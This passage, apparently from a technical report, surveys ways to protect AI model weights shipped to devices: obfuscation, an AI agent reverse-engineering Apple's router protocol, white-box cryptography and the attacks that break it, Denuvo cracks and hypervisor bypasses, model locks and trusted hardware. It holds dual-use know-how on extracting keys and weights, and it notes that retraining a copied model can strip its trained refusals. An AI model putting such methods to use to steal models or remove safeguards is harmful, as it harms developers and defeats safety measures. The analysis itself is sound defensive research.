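A thief who only wants the model's answers may not need any of these tools. ModelObfuscator produces a disguised model and the engine that runs it, and the developer ships both. The disguise itself does not stop an attacker from copying the pair into another product. A compiled model is in some ways even easier to reuse, because Glow and TVM provide a function that runs the network on an input and returns the answer. Neither the ModelObfuscator nor the DynaMO paper tested such reuse. The closest evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who used models through the apps that contained them, without having to read the model files.

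The argument that obfuscation stops understanding but not reuse is therefore mostly right, though reuse has limits. A copied engine runs only on the processors and systems that the developer compiled it for. The developer can also make the engine depend on a licence check or on other parts of the app, which the attacker then has to deal with too. And the thief can't easily retrain the model. This matters if the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests, because further training is one way to remove the refusals. It matters much less if the safeguard is a separate filter in the app.

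Obfuscation still adds work for a competitor who wants to improve the model or a researcher who wants to study it. How long that work takes increasingly depends on AI.

### AI and the labour of reverse engineering

In *You Bought It, They Bricked It*, Humphries describes one recent case in detail. Apple had stopped making its AirPort routers, and the program that owners use to configure them was about to lose support. To replace the program, Humphries had to work out the encrypted, undocumented protocol it used to communicate with the router. He used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, running GPT-5.5.

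Humphries first asked the agent to reconstruct the source code of Apple's program from its machine code. This went slowly because most of the code dealt with windows and buttons, and the reconstruction was hard to check. So he recorded the program as it ran, collecting about 2,700 snapshots of its interface and 57,000 network packets. The agent used a debugger to see which encryption routines ran and to capture the keys for each session, as hobbyists had once taken disc keys from the memory of video players. It then wrote its own version, compared its messages with those of the original, and revised the code wherever they differed. After about 870 rounds it had a working replacement, which Humphries tested on six router models.

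Humphries estimates that repeating the job would take four to five days of human work, instead of the months he would expect it to take manually. The estimate leaves out the time he spent finding the method, and nobody did the job by hand for comparison. The agent also needed a lot of help. Humphries chose what to record, noticed what was missing, checked the comparisons and reset routers that the agent had left unusable. Apple's program still contained symbols (the names of functions), which obfuscation normally removes, so it wasn't a hard target in that respect.

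The case shows that guesses about how a program works are now easy to produce, and that the human effort goes into finding out which are correct. Humphries needed real routers to check them, and a router once rejected a sequence of messages that the agent had accepted as equivalent. Checking a copied model is easier because the original is on the same machine. An AI agent can run the original and its own reconstruction on the same inputs and compare the outputs, as Liu and colleagues did with their recompiled networks. It can also narrow down an error by comparing the results layer by layer. Obfuscation that hides the intermediate results, as DynaMO's does, makes errors harder to locate, but the final outputs can still be compared.

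## Hiding keys in software, and what theory says about it

When an app decrypts its model with ordinary encryption software, an attacker can find the key by searching the app's memory, because keys look more random than most data. In *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation*, Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) proposed software in which the key never appears as separate data. They worked at Cloakware, a Canadian software-protection company, and mainly wanted to protect films, music and books sold over the internet.

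### A cipher made of tables

AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time, in ten rounds. In each round it combines every byte x with a byte k of key material by the operation ⊕, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. It then replaces the result using a fixed public table, S, and mixes the bytes with one another. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a developer who knows the key can work out the first two steps in advance for all of them and ship the results as a table:

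T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

The app now looks up T(x) and never handles k. This alone does not hide k, because anyone can look up T(0), which equals S(k), and invert the public table S to get k.

Chow and colleagues therefore relabelled the inputs and outputs of each table at random. If F and G are two random relabellings, the app contains

T′ = G ∘ T ∘ F⁻¹

where ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first. The next table, R′ = H ∘ R ∘ G⁻¹, begins by undoing G, so the two together give

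R′ ∘ T′ = H ∘ R ∘ T ∘ F⁻¹

G cancels out, though it never appears in the app on its own. No one can work out the key from T′ alone, because many combinations of key and relabelling produce the same table.

A single table for the whole AES cipher would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, but it would be about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. The practical design uses many small tables, which total 770,048 bytes and need 3,104 lookups for each 16-byte block, while a fast ordinary version of AES needs 4,352 bytes of tables and about 300 operations. The designers also relabelled the data that enters and leaves the cipher, and had other parts of the application undo this, so that the tables would be of little use by themselves. They conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists and aimed for protection that would last a while.

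### How attackers recovered the keys

The designers estimated that trying the possibilities for the weakest type of table would take about 2⁴⁸ steps, or three days on a 1 GHz computer. The attack in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2005) took fewer than 2³⁰ steps, or about a second at the same rate.

They studied the tables in combination. The tables for a quarter of a round form a box with four bytes going in and four coming out, and the attacker can choose what goes in. Suppose the attacker varies one input byte and keeps the other three constant. Changing one of the constants then has a simple effect inside the box, which is to combine a hidden value with some fixed number β. By comparing the outputs before and after the change, the attacker obtains the function

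f(y) = Q(Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ β)

where Q is the secret relabelling of an output byte. The full set of these functions, one for each β, is enough to work out most of Q. Ordinary linear equations supply the rest, and three consecutive rounds yield the whole key. The relabelling disguised each table well, but it couldn't disguise the structure of AES, which is public and which the tables have to reproduce when they work together.

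This attack requires detailed knowledge of how the tables are arranged, so vendors kept their designs secret and changed them after a break. In 2016 researchers found an attack that works without this knowledge, called differential computation analysis. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the original paper, explains the method. It is adapted from attacks on smart cards, in which the attacker measures the card's power consumption. In software, the attacker runs the program on many inputs and records the memory it reads and writes. The attacker then guesses one byte of the key, uses the guess to predict one bit of the calculation for each input, and checks whether anything in the recordings varies with the predicted bit. Only the right guess produces a recognisable pattern. Since the attacker can test each of the key's 16 bytes separately,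 there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to check instead of 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

The pattern survives because the usual design relabels four bits at a time to keep the tables small, and relabelling only 16 values doesn't erase the statistical link to the key. A related method, fault analysis, changes a value in the middle of the calculation and compares the wrong result with the right one. Neither method requires much knowledge of the design, and Alpirez Bock and colleagues used the two to extract keys from four publicly available programs.

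Differential computation analysis doesn't work when a remote computer handles the relabelling of both the input and the output, and fault analysis doesn't work on relabelled output. But a video player has to undo the output relabelling itself before it can show the film, and an app that decrypts a model for its own engine has to do the same.

### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, the WhibOx contests have invited programmers to publish white-box programs with a hidden key, and attackers to find the keys. The organisers started the contests partly because companies were relying on secret home-made designs.

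| Year | Algorithm | Entries | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | Almost 5 days |

The first contest gave an entry n(n+1)/2 points for surviving n days. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) lists 406 points for the winner and 78 for the runner-up, which correspond to 28 and 12 days, although the organisers' slides from WhibOx (2019) give the winner 29 days. Three entries in the 2019 contest were still unbroken when it closed. Goubin, Rivain and Wang later broke all three in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (2020). The 51-day figure and the 2024 survival time come from Wikipedia's *White box cryptography*.

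In 2021 the organisers switched to ECDSA, a method of producing digital signatures, for which there was hardly any published white-box research. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly the entries were broken. ECDSA requires a new secret number for every signature, and using the same number for two different messages reveals the key. The paper reports such a repetition in 60% of the entries. The 35 hours therefore reflect difficulties with signatures that don't arise when an app decrypts a model with AES.

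The AES results are more relevant, but they don't predict how long a commercial product will last. The attackers received the source code of each entry and competed mostly for prestige, with a first prize of $600 in 2024. Vendors usually add other kinds of obfuscation, and some replace the software regularly, hoping each version will be out of use before anyone breaks it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues think regular replacement makes sense only for data of short-term interest, such as a live football match. That would exclude a model its developer intends to sell for a year.

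### Widevine's software level

*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) describes Widevine, Google's DRM system for streamed video, as the most widespread of its kind, running on billions of devices. On many phones, Widevine relies on protected hardware. Devices without it use Level 3, which runs entirely in software and included a white-box version of AES. In 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan announced on Twitter that this white-box version was vulnerable to fault analysis, according to *Revisiting Widevine L3*, the summary of a 2025 hack.lu talk.

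Patat and colleagues later recovered film keys from Widevine without attacking the cipher. Each Widevine device has a root secret, which starts a chain of keys that ends with the key for a particular film. *Breaking Widevine L3 in Android*, the companion web page to *Exploring Widevine*, explains that the software left this secret readable in memory while it ran. The researchers copied it and followed the chain to the film key, despite heavy obfuscation of the surrounding code. The same team has also examined how streaming apps use Widevine, and *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues, 2024) studies the Widevine protocol mathematically.

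Streaming services limit their losses by sending less valuable material to devices with weaker protection. They store each film in several resolutions, and many send at most standard definition to phones that have only Level 3. The practice predates Buchanan's announcement, so it was a precaution more than a reaction. It works because customers will accept a worse picture on a cheap phone. A model developer could similarly offer a smaller model to devices without protected hardware, but would have to assume that people will copy it.

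### Why a hidden key does little for a model

Chow and colleagues acknowledged that hiding the key may seem pointless, since an attacker who controls the decryption software can let it decrypt. They answered that this attacker gains the use of one machine, whereas someone who publishes a key can break the protection for every customer at once. The argument is good for pay television, where one key may open many programmes, but weaker for a model, because a thief needs only the decrypted file.

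Speed also restricts what white-box software can protect. A 4 GB model consists of 250 million blocks of 16 bytes, so decrypting it with the 2002 design would take

250,000,000 × 3,104 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹¹ lookups

At a billion lookups per second, that takes about 13 minutes. Chow and colleagues recommended using the white-box cipher only to decrypt a second key, which an ordinary cipher then uses to decrypt most of the data at normal speed. With a model, the second key appears in memory shortly before the weights do, and an attacker can take either one without breaking the white-box cipher.

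A developer could avoid decrypting the weights by designing the network's arithmetic to work on disguised weights. DynaMO's scaling factors are a simple example, but an attacker can still copy the scaled weights together with the engine that runs them. Alpirez Bock and colleagues call this code lifting. It also works on the cipher itself, since an attacker who copies a program with a hidden key can use it to decrypt the same data without finding the key.

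### What a perfect obfuscator would do

Theorists have asked how much any obfuscator could hide, however cleverly someone designed it. The ideal is a "virtual black box", meaning that someone who has the obfuscated program learns nothing more than someone who can only send it inputs and see the answers. To make this precise, let O(P) be the obfuscated version of a program P. For every efficient attacker A who examines O(P), there must be an efficient simulator S that can only query P and does almost equally well:

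|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[Sᴾ = 1]| ≤ ε

Here an output of 1 stands for any yes-or-no conclusion about the program, and ε quickly becomes negligible as the secrets get longer. The obfuscated program must also give the same answers as P without being vastly larger or slower.

Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their argument uses two small programs that share two long random secrets, α and β:

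C(x) = β if x = α, and otherwise 0

D(p) = 1 if the program p returns β when given α, and otherwise 0

Someone who has both programs in obfuscated form can feed C to D, which returns 1, or feed D a program that always returns 0, in which case D returns 0. This lets anyone with the code tell C from the program that always returns 0. Someone who can only send queries can't do this, because C returns 0 for every input except α, and with a 128-bit secret the chance of guessing α is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Better obfuscation doesn't help, since D works with any program that behaves like C. C and D can be combined into a single program with a switch between them, and nobody can turn that program into a virtual black box. The full proof also has to handle the case where the obfuscated C is too long for D to accept as input.

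The proof applies to specially constructed programs that can take their own code as input and respond to it, which image classifiers and ciphers don't normally do. Alpirez Bock and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the result extends to white-box ciphers, and there is no such theorem for neural networks. Some simple programs can come close to the ideal under standard assumptions. For example, a login program can check a typed password against a stored, scrambled form from which nobody can practically recover the original.

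The theorem by Barak and colleagues also doesn't establish how long an attack would take. An obfuscator falls short of the ideal whether it leaks one harmless fact or every weight, and extracting the weights could take an hour or a year. A developer who needs six months of protection therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as the contests and extraction studies.

### A weaker promise that theorists can keep

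The same paper proposed a more modest goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs have the same size and always give the same answers, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated program came from. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first plausible way to do this for general programs. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2021) how to base it on problems that cryptographers had studied for years and believed to be hard, though nobody has proved that they are.

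The benefit of this for a model is less clear. The guarantee implies the obfuscated program leaks no more than any other program of the same size with the same behaviour. If any such program hides the weights, the obfuscated version does too, but nobody has shown that one exists for a useful neural network. The method is also far too slow to try. Researchers have run early forms of general-purpose obfuscation only on toy programs, and these methods could not handle even a small image classifier.

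Even the virtual black box would hide only the weights, and a customer could still copy the whole program and run it.

### Programs that nobody can copy

An ordinary program is a string of bits, which a computer can copy exactly. Given the same inputs on an equivalent machine, the copy does what the original does. A developer can make the program check which machine it is on, but the machine's identity is another input, which the device's owner can fake. Software alone therefore can't prevent copying. To prevent it, the program has to depend on something the attacker can't duplicate, such as a remote server, a piece of hardware or, in principle, a quantum state.

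*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) explores the hardware option, describing a program that works only once. The developer breaks the calculation into logic gates and encrypts each gate. Every bit of the input has two keys, one for 0 and one for 1. A user with one key for each bit can follow the encrypted gates to a single answer and learns nothing else. Each pair of keys is stored in a simple memory chip, which releases one key and erases the other. Anyone can copy the encrypted gates, but they can't run them without unused chips.

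This approach gives a strong guarantee and requires very little of the hardware, but the encrypted gates for a language model would take up an enormous amount of space. A model with 4 billion weights performs about 4 billion multiplications for each token. If each multiplication took 100 gates of 32 bytes, the gates for a single token would take up about 13 TB, and the next token would need a new set.

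In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009), Aaronson suggested basing copy protection instead on the fact that quantum physics does not allow anyone to exactly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. A developer might therefore deliver a program as a quantum state that lets the customer calculate the program's function, but that nobody can turn into two states that both do so. Aaronson showed that this is possible for any function that an attacker can't learn from its outputs, provided that everyone has access to a certain idealised quantum device, called an oracle. The oracle is a tool for proofs, and nobody can build it.

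Ananth and La Placa proved in *Secure Software Leasing* (2021), under cryptographic assumptions, that quantum copy protection is impossible for some functions, even though they are hard to learn from their answers. Like those in the obfuscation result, the counterexamples are artificial and leave open whether a particular useful program can be protected. A more basic practical obstacle is that the customer would need a quantum computer that could store the state reliably between uses.

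### Calculating with encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but the results are also encrypted, so reading them still requires the key. In a toy version, the secret weight is 5, the key is 100, and the developer ships their sum, 105. To multiply the weight by 3, the user multiplies 105 by 3 and gets 315. Someone who knows the key can then subtract 3 × 100 to find the true answer, 15. Real schemes are much more complicated and much slower, but their results also have to be decrypted.

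The user therefore has an answer that only a key holder can read. If the developer gives the user the key, the user can decrypt the weights with it too. If the developer keeps the key on a server, the user has to send every result there for decryption. The model then no longer works offline, and the developer might as well run it on the server, which would be far faster.

The server would also have to check what it was decrypting. A user could send in the encrypted weights and claim they were an answer. The user could easily disguise them, since homomorphic encryption lets anyone transform encrypted data in ways the server wouldn't recognise. The developer would need proof that each result came from running the model properly, and even then the answers would reveal something about the weights.

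To make this work offline, the developer could put the key inside a small obfuscated program that checks the proof and decrypts only genuine answers. Garg, Gentry and colleagues used this combination in 2013 to extend their obfuscator from simple programs to complicated ones. Only the checker and the decryption routine need obfuscation, but the key is on the user's machine again, and obfuscating even that small program with known methods would be too slow for practical use.

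## Licence checks and anti-tamper software

Developers rely mostly on licence checks, because homomorphic encryption and provable obfuscation are far too slow for commercial use. A licence check tests whether the user has the right to run the program and stops the program if the test fails. Anti-tamper software is meant to keep the user from removing the check. Game publishers have used the two together for years, and companies that supply them now sell similar protection for AI models.

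### From damaged disks to activation servers

In the late 1970s and 1980s, publishers sold programs on floppy disks with deliberate faults, such as a damaged spot or a track in a non-standard format. Ordinary copying software failed at the fault or left it out, and the program would not start from a disk without it. Hobbyists responded by writing copying software that reproduced the faults and by altering programs to stop checking for them. In 1984 Laind Huntsman, who led software development at the protection company Formaster, said that no system had resisted copying for more than a few months.

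Makers of expensive professional software preferred dongles, small devices that plug into the computer. The simplest dongle returns a fixed number, which anyone can record and replay. A better one uses a stored secret to calculate a new reply to each random number the program sends, so old recordings are useless. Attackers then had to extract the secret and write an emulator, a program that replies as the dongle would, or alter the software so that it no longer needed a reply. Some vendors made that alteration harder by moving a small part of the program into the dongle, which the attacker then had to reconstruct.

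Serial numbers cost almost nothing by comparison. Early programs checked the number the customer typed in against an arithmetic rule, such as requiring its digits to add up to a multiple of seven. Anyone who found the rule in the program could write a key generator that produced as many valid numbers as people wanted. Digital signatures prevented this because only the vendor could sign a number, but thousands of people could still share one genuine number.

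Online activation deals with sharing. The program calculates a fingerprint of the computer from details of its parts and sends it to the vendor's server with the serial number. The server counts how many computers have used that number and, if the customer is within the limit, returns a signed licence L for that fingerprint. From then on, the program runs only if

signature(L) is valid, and fingerprint(L) = fingerprint(this computer)

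The server can reject a licence number that too many people have used, but the program makes the final check on the customer's computer, often offline.

### Cracks and bypasses

An attacker who owns the computer can bypass the licence check without forging the signature. After the program checks the signature, an instruction makes it continue or stop depending on the result, and the attacker can change that instruction so that the program always continues. The attacker can also leave the program unchanged and give it a false fingerprint, date or dongle reply, because all three reach it through a machine the attacker controls.

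Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* calls the two methods a crack and a bypass. A crack changes the game's code to remove or disable the protection, while a bypass leaves the game mostly intact and gives the protection false information from outside. Making a crack requires finding and understanding the checks in that particular game, but players can then run the result like any other program. A bypass can be much quicker to make and to adapt to other games because its maker only has to imitate the information that the checks collect, but players have to run extra software alongside the game.

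A developer can avoid the yes-or-no decision by making the licence supply something the program needs, such as the key to an encrypted part. Changing an instruction then doesn't help someone without a licence, because that part stays encrypted. The encryption is less of an obstacle to a customer with a licence, since the program decrypts the part for them.

### Denuvo's layers

Denuvo Anti-Tamper, from the security company Irdeto, is the best-known attempt to slow down game cracking. It first appeared in 2014 with the football game FIFA 15, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end*. It uses online activation with a hardware fingerprint, limits the number of activations and periodically contacts a server.

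Denuvo also virtualises parts of the game's code. It does this by translating selected functions from the processor's normal instructions into a private instruction set and adding an interpreter, a simulated processor that runs them. An analyst who opens one of these functions finds the interpreter and a stream of numbers, and has to work out the private instruction set to understand the function.

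This slows the program down, because the interpreter needs many real instructions for each private one. Suppose that a game spends a fraction p of its running time in code that becomes s times slower. Its new running time, compared with the old, is

T = (1 − p) + p × s

If protection makes a piece of code run 50 times slower and the unprotected game spends 0.1% of its time in that code, the game takes about 5% longer to run. If it spends 10% of its time there, the game takes 5.9 times as long. Publishers therefore have to protect functions that matter to the game but don't run often.

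The checks are scattered. Antipov's *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать*, a Russian blog post on why Denuvo is hard to crack, describes hundreds of them, along with false branches. A cracker who understands one mechanism still has to deal with the others, and a missed check can stop the game hours after it starts.

Denuvo's protection has worked unevenly. Tom's Hardware reports that crackers took about a month to defeat the 2014 version, and that an upgrade then went uncracked for about a year and a half. By 2017 cracks were again appearing on the day of release. Between 2020 and 2025 apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were still working on Denuvo, and most protected games remained uncracked. Paying customers complained throughout that the protection made games stutter, which Denuvo denied.

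### The events of 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a demonstration of bypassing Denuvo with a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system. The hypervisor supplied false answers to Denuvo's checks. One of the bypass makers argued that Denuvo, which runs as an ordinary application, could therefore never reliably detect software at a lower level.

Pirates soon used the method on new games. A bypassed copy of Resident Evil Requiem appeared about an hour after the game's release, and one of Crimson Desert appeared the day it was released. Conventional cracks could take months, according to TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses*. Players took a considerable risk, because software beneath the operating system has complete control of the computer, and a flaw in it could let someone else take over.

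Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing updated versions of Denuvo that would not slow games down or themselves run beneath Windows. TechSpot reported that the bypass for a Mega Man collection took a few days instead of hours. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* mentions a rumour that some games would have to contact a server every 14 days, which would also inconvenience paying customers.

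Meanwhile, voices38 continued to make conventional cracks. The one for Resident Evil Requiem came about 40 days after the game's release and reportedly took two weeks, after long work on the necessary tools. TweakTown describes the game as the first from 2026 to have Denuvo stripped by a cracker. However, DSOGaming wrote that with one of voices38's cracks, Denuvo would still run in the background. A cracker can disable checks without deleting all the code behind them, so "removed" can mean different things in different reports.

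Maruccia reported that every known PC game with Denuvo, except some virtual-reality titles, now had a crack or a bypass. The claim is based on a list kept by a Reddit community and doesn't distinguish between clean cracks and risky bypasses. Most cracks still came long after a game's launch. Crackers released six cracks on one day, but Notebookcheck points out that none were for games released in 2026.

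In September the group RUNE released a crack for Assassin's Creed Mirage, a 2023 game, that removed all of the protection code. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* lists what RUNE removed: 200 of Denuvo's simulated processors, 34 functions virtualised with another product, VMProtect, 261 obfuscated functions and 25,000 relocated ones. The main program file shrank from 496 to 102 MB. On one fast PC the average frame rate rose by 15% and the minimum by 76%. This is some evidence for the customers' complaints, but it comes from one game on one machine.

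Sobiraj (2026) reported on 28 September, in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, that DenuvOwO, the group that had published most of the hypervisor bypasses, had announced its end. Two weeks earlier, Irdeto had sued voices38 over cracks for 26 games (VGC, *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). Many people assumed that the group ended because of the lawsuit, but nobody has confirmed it. Tom's Hardware expected others to take over, since the group had built its method from common open-source tools.

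The promised countermeasure seems to have arrived in October. PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto улучшила защиту Denuvo в Star Wars* reported that Star Wars: Galactic Racer, released on the 6th, had no bypass at first, unlike most of the year's Denuvo games. DonanımHaber's *Denuvo’dan yeni hamle*, a Turkish report, attributed this to new technology that blocked the hypervisor method, although neither Irdeto nor the game's developer had made a statement. It also said that about 60 games had become uncrackable, which is doubtful. GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* says DenuvOwO had already bypassed more than 60 games, so the Turkish report may have confused the two figures.

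The improvement was real but short-lived. PlayGround.ru's *У Irdeto опять проблемы* reported that the bypass maker ARTIFACT had returned after several weeks' absence and confirmed that Irdeto had strengthened Denuvo, forcing a revision of the hypervisor. By the end of October ARTIFACT had released a bypass for Galactic Racer too, according to PlayGround.ru's *ARTIFACT выпустили гипервизор-взломы для Star Wars*, so the game had roughly three weeks of protection. In November voices38, who had published nothing for over a month, cracked Phantom Blade Zero less than a month after its release. By then the game had sold more than 4 million copies, according to eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked*.

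Nearly all of this record comes from the trade press, which depends heavily on what anonymous crackers say about their own work. The release dates of pirated copies are fairly easy to verify, since anyone can see when a copy appears, but claims about how a countermeasure works or why a group stopped are much harder to check.

### What a few weeks are worth

A few weeks of protection can be worth a lot of money to a publisher. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much in a study of 86 Denuvo-protected games. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, the games were released on Steam, the largest PC games shop, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

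Volckmann relied on what he called "the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", in a passage that TweakTown quotes. Some games were cracked within days, while others lasted for months or were never cracked. If the timing is mostly luck, games that nobody has cracked yet show how a cracked game of the same age would have sold without the crack. He needed this randomness because cracked and uncracked games could also differ in popularity or price, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

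Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a game lost about 20% of its revenue if it was cracked in the first week and about 5% if it was cracked after six weeks. It puts the average loss at 19%, whereas heise online's *Games* reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks. After twelve weeks, most games earned so little that a crack made practically no difference.

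For a game that would earn $50 million in its first twelve weeks without a crack, these percentages imply

loss from a crack in the first week = 20% × $50 million = $10 million

loss from a crack after six weeks = 5% × $50 million = $2.5 million

Six weeks without a crack would then be worth about $7.5 million, minus Denuvo's fees and the cost of adding it to the game. Protection can therefore pay for itself even if it is eventually cracked. Volckmann recommended removing it once it has been cracked, since some customers strongly dislike DRM, and several publishers have done so.

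Publishers don't release weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts, which makes the figures imprecise. Crackers also choose their targets, and if they prefer popular games, the timing of a crack isn't random. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the comparison can't show how many customers stayed away because of it. The sample also ends before the hypervisor bypasses. A bypass that puts the player's computer at risk may reduce sales less than a clean crack on the same day, but the study has no data on that.

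A model developer gains less from the same delay if the model brings in revenue steadily over two years, because three weeks is only about 3% of that period.

### Protection products for AI models

Irdeto now sells protection for models as well as games. Its *AI model protection to enable digital rights management* advertises a product that ties a model to particular processors, secure chips, operating-system versions and software libraries. Customers can buy licences limited by time or by use. Irdeto claims the product prevents a model from running on an unauthorised system even if someone has copied the file or reverse-engineered it.

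PACE Anti-Piracy's iLok system manages licences for many music programs. The company's *Fusion AI* describes a package in which the developer encrypts the weights, hides the key with white-box cryptography and combines the model, decryption code and engine into a single obfuscated program that decrypts the weights on demand. PACE states that sensitive data is never exposed in memory, and that its protection in general lasts for years rather than hours or days.

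Neither product page reports an independent test of the vendor's claims, though some of them are plausible. An encrypted model tied to a licence should be useless to someone who copies only the file. Tying the model to a secure chip that holds its own secrets is also stronger than tying it to a processor's identity number. The software has to read that number from the machine, and an attacker could supply a false one, which is the kind of deception that defeated Denuvo.

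PACE's claim about memory is harder to accept as stated. Decrypting weights on demand can reduce how much is readable at any moment, but each weight must still be in a usable form when the engine multiplies by it, even if that form is disguised, as in DynaMO.

### Networks that need a secret key

Researchers have also tried to build the licence into the model itself. *Deep-Lock* (2020) describes a scheme that encrypts each weight wᵢ separately. A key schedule, a procedure that expands one secret into many, turns a master key K into a different key kᵢ for each weight. The developer distributes the locked weights

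w′ᵢ = E(wᵢ, kᵢ)

where E is an encryption step based on a substitution table. For each query, the user supplies a master key, from which the software calculates the individual keys and reverses the step:

wᵢ = D(w′ᵢ, kᵢ)

The correct master key restores every weight to its original value, so the network works normally, while a wrong key produces incorrect weights and therefore incorrect predictions. This improves on an ordinary licence check because the program makes no yes-or-no decision that an attacker could change.

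An authorised user of Deep-Lock has the master key, or runs an app that has it. Unlocking produces the original weights, and anyone who copies them at that point has a normal network that needs no key. Like file encryption, Deep-Lock therefore protects against someone who obtains only the locked file, but is weak against an attacker who owns the device.

*Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away* (2021) proposes M-LOCK, a scheme that puts the key in the input instead of the weights. The network classifies an image properly only if the image carries a certificate, a mark the developer designed. Otherwise, its predictions are poor. The lock is part of the network, so a thief who copies the weights also copies the lock, and there is no decrypted version in memory to steal.

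The certificate is the weak point when the network runs on a customer's device. The app has to add this mark to each image before passing it to the network, and the device's owner can examine the image at that stage. If one mark works for all images, the owner needs to find it only once. Someone with a set of labelled images could also try to retrain an M-LOCK network to give the right answers without the mark, because the network must still contain what it learned about recognising images. Retraining would achieve little against Deep-Lock, whose encrypted weights are close to noise until the software unlocks them.

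These locks make more sense when an attacker is likely to get the model but not the key, for instance by stealing a file on its way to the customer. They offer much less protection against a paying customer, who needs a working key or certificate to use the model.

### A valid licence and a copied model

Like a customer extracting a model, a game cracker often starts with a legitimate copy. But the cracked copy has to run for people without a licence, so the cracker must remove the licence checks mixed in with the game's code or make them pass. The customer extracting a model can pass every check with a valid licence. Once the app has verified the licence and decrypted the weights, they are in memory on the customer's computer. The weights contain no licence check, so the customer can copy them, rebuild the model for a standard engine and give it to people without a licence.

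Licence restrictions don't change this. A licence can stop the app after a month or a thousand queries, but it doesn't affect weights that someone copied on the first day. Price is rarely an obstacle either. Ren and colleagues used only free apps in their large study.

Anti-tamper software can make the copying harder. It can check for debuggers and leave the model encrypted if it finds one, although this check also runs on the owner's machine. It can also hide how the engine arranges the weights, making the model harder to rebuild. Denuvo's record with games suggests that such measures could hold off attackers for weeks or months, but nobody has published a comparable record for models.

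Virtualised code is particularly hard to use where a model would need it most. A game can spend nearly all its time outside the virtualised functions, but an inference engine spends most of its time in a few short loops that multiply inputs by weights. If those loops take up 95% of the running time and virtualisation makes them 50 times slower, then

T = 0.05 + 0.95 × 50 = 47.55

A phone that produced 20 tokens per second would then need more than two seconds per token. A developer can virtualise the licence check and the code that decrypts the model, since these run only once, but the multiplication loops have to run at full speed, with weights they can use directly.

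## Running the model inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets an engine compute with unencrypted weights at close to full speed while the processor stops the rest of the machine from reading them. By contrast, encrypted files, hidden keys and licence checks all leave readable weights in ordinary memory once the app is running. The machine's owner can still start and stop a program in a TEE, but can't use a debugger to read its memory.

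### From encrypted file to answer

The developer encrypts the model and ships it with a small program that runs inside the TEE. This program contains the inference engine but no key, so an attacker who copies both files can't decrypt the model. When a customer starts the program, the processor loads it into the TEE and calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The program then creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE, can decrypt it.

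Next, the program requests a remote attestation, which is a signed proof from the hardware of what software it is running. The processor signs the report with a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for:

report = Sign(m, p, n)

Here m is the hash, p is the temporary public key, and n is a random number that the developer's server has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The server checks the signature, that m matches the hash of the approved program, and that the processor has the latest security fixes. If these checks pass, the server encrypts the model's key with p and sends it. Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the weights, runs the model, and passes only the answers to the rest of the machine.

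Attackers usually get around a licence check by changing the program to skip it. Here, that also changes m, so the server won't send the model's key. The customer needs to connect only once if the program stores the key in sealed form, encrypted so that only the same program on the same processor can read it.

### What the developer has to trust

The developer depends most on the chip manufacturer, because anyone who obtains a valid signing key can forge reports. The developer's own program also has to be free of bugs that would leak the weights, which is easier if the program is small. On Intel's servers, a TEE called SGX protects a single program along with a thin layer of supporting software. A newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. TDX is much easier to work with, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and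 colleagues, 2025) points out that its users have to trust that entire operating system.

Nvidia has extended the idea to its data-centre graphics chips (GPUs). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, very complex and hard to inspect, so a developer has to trust much of it without checking.

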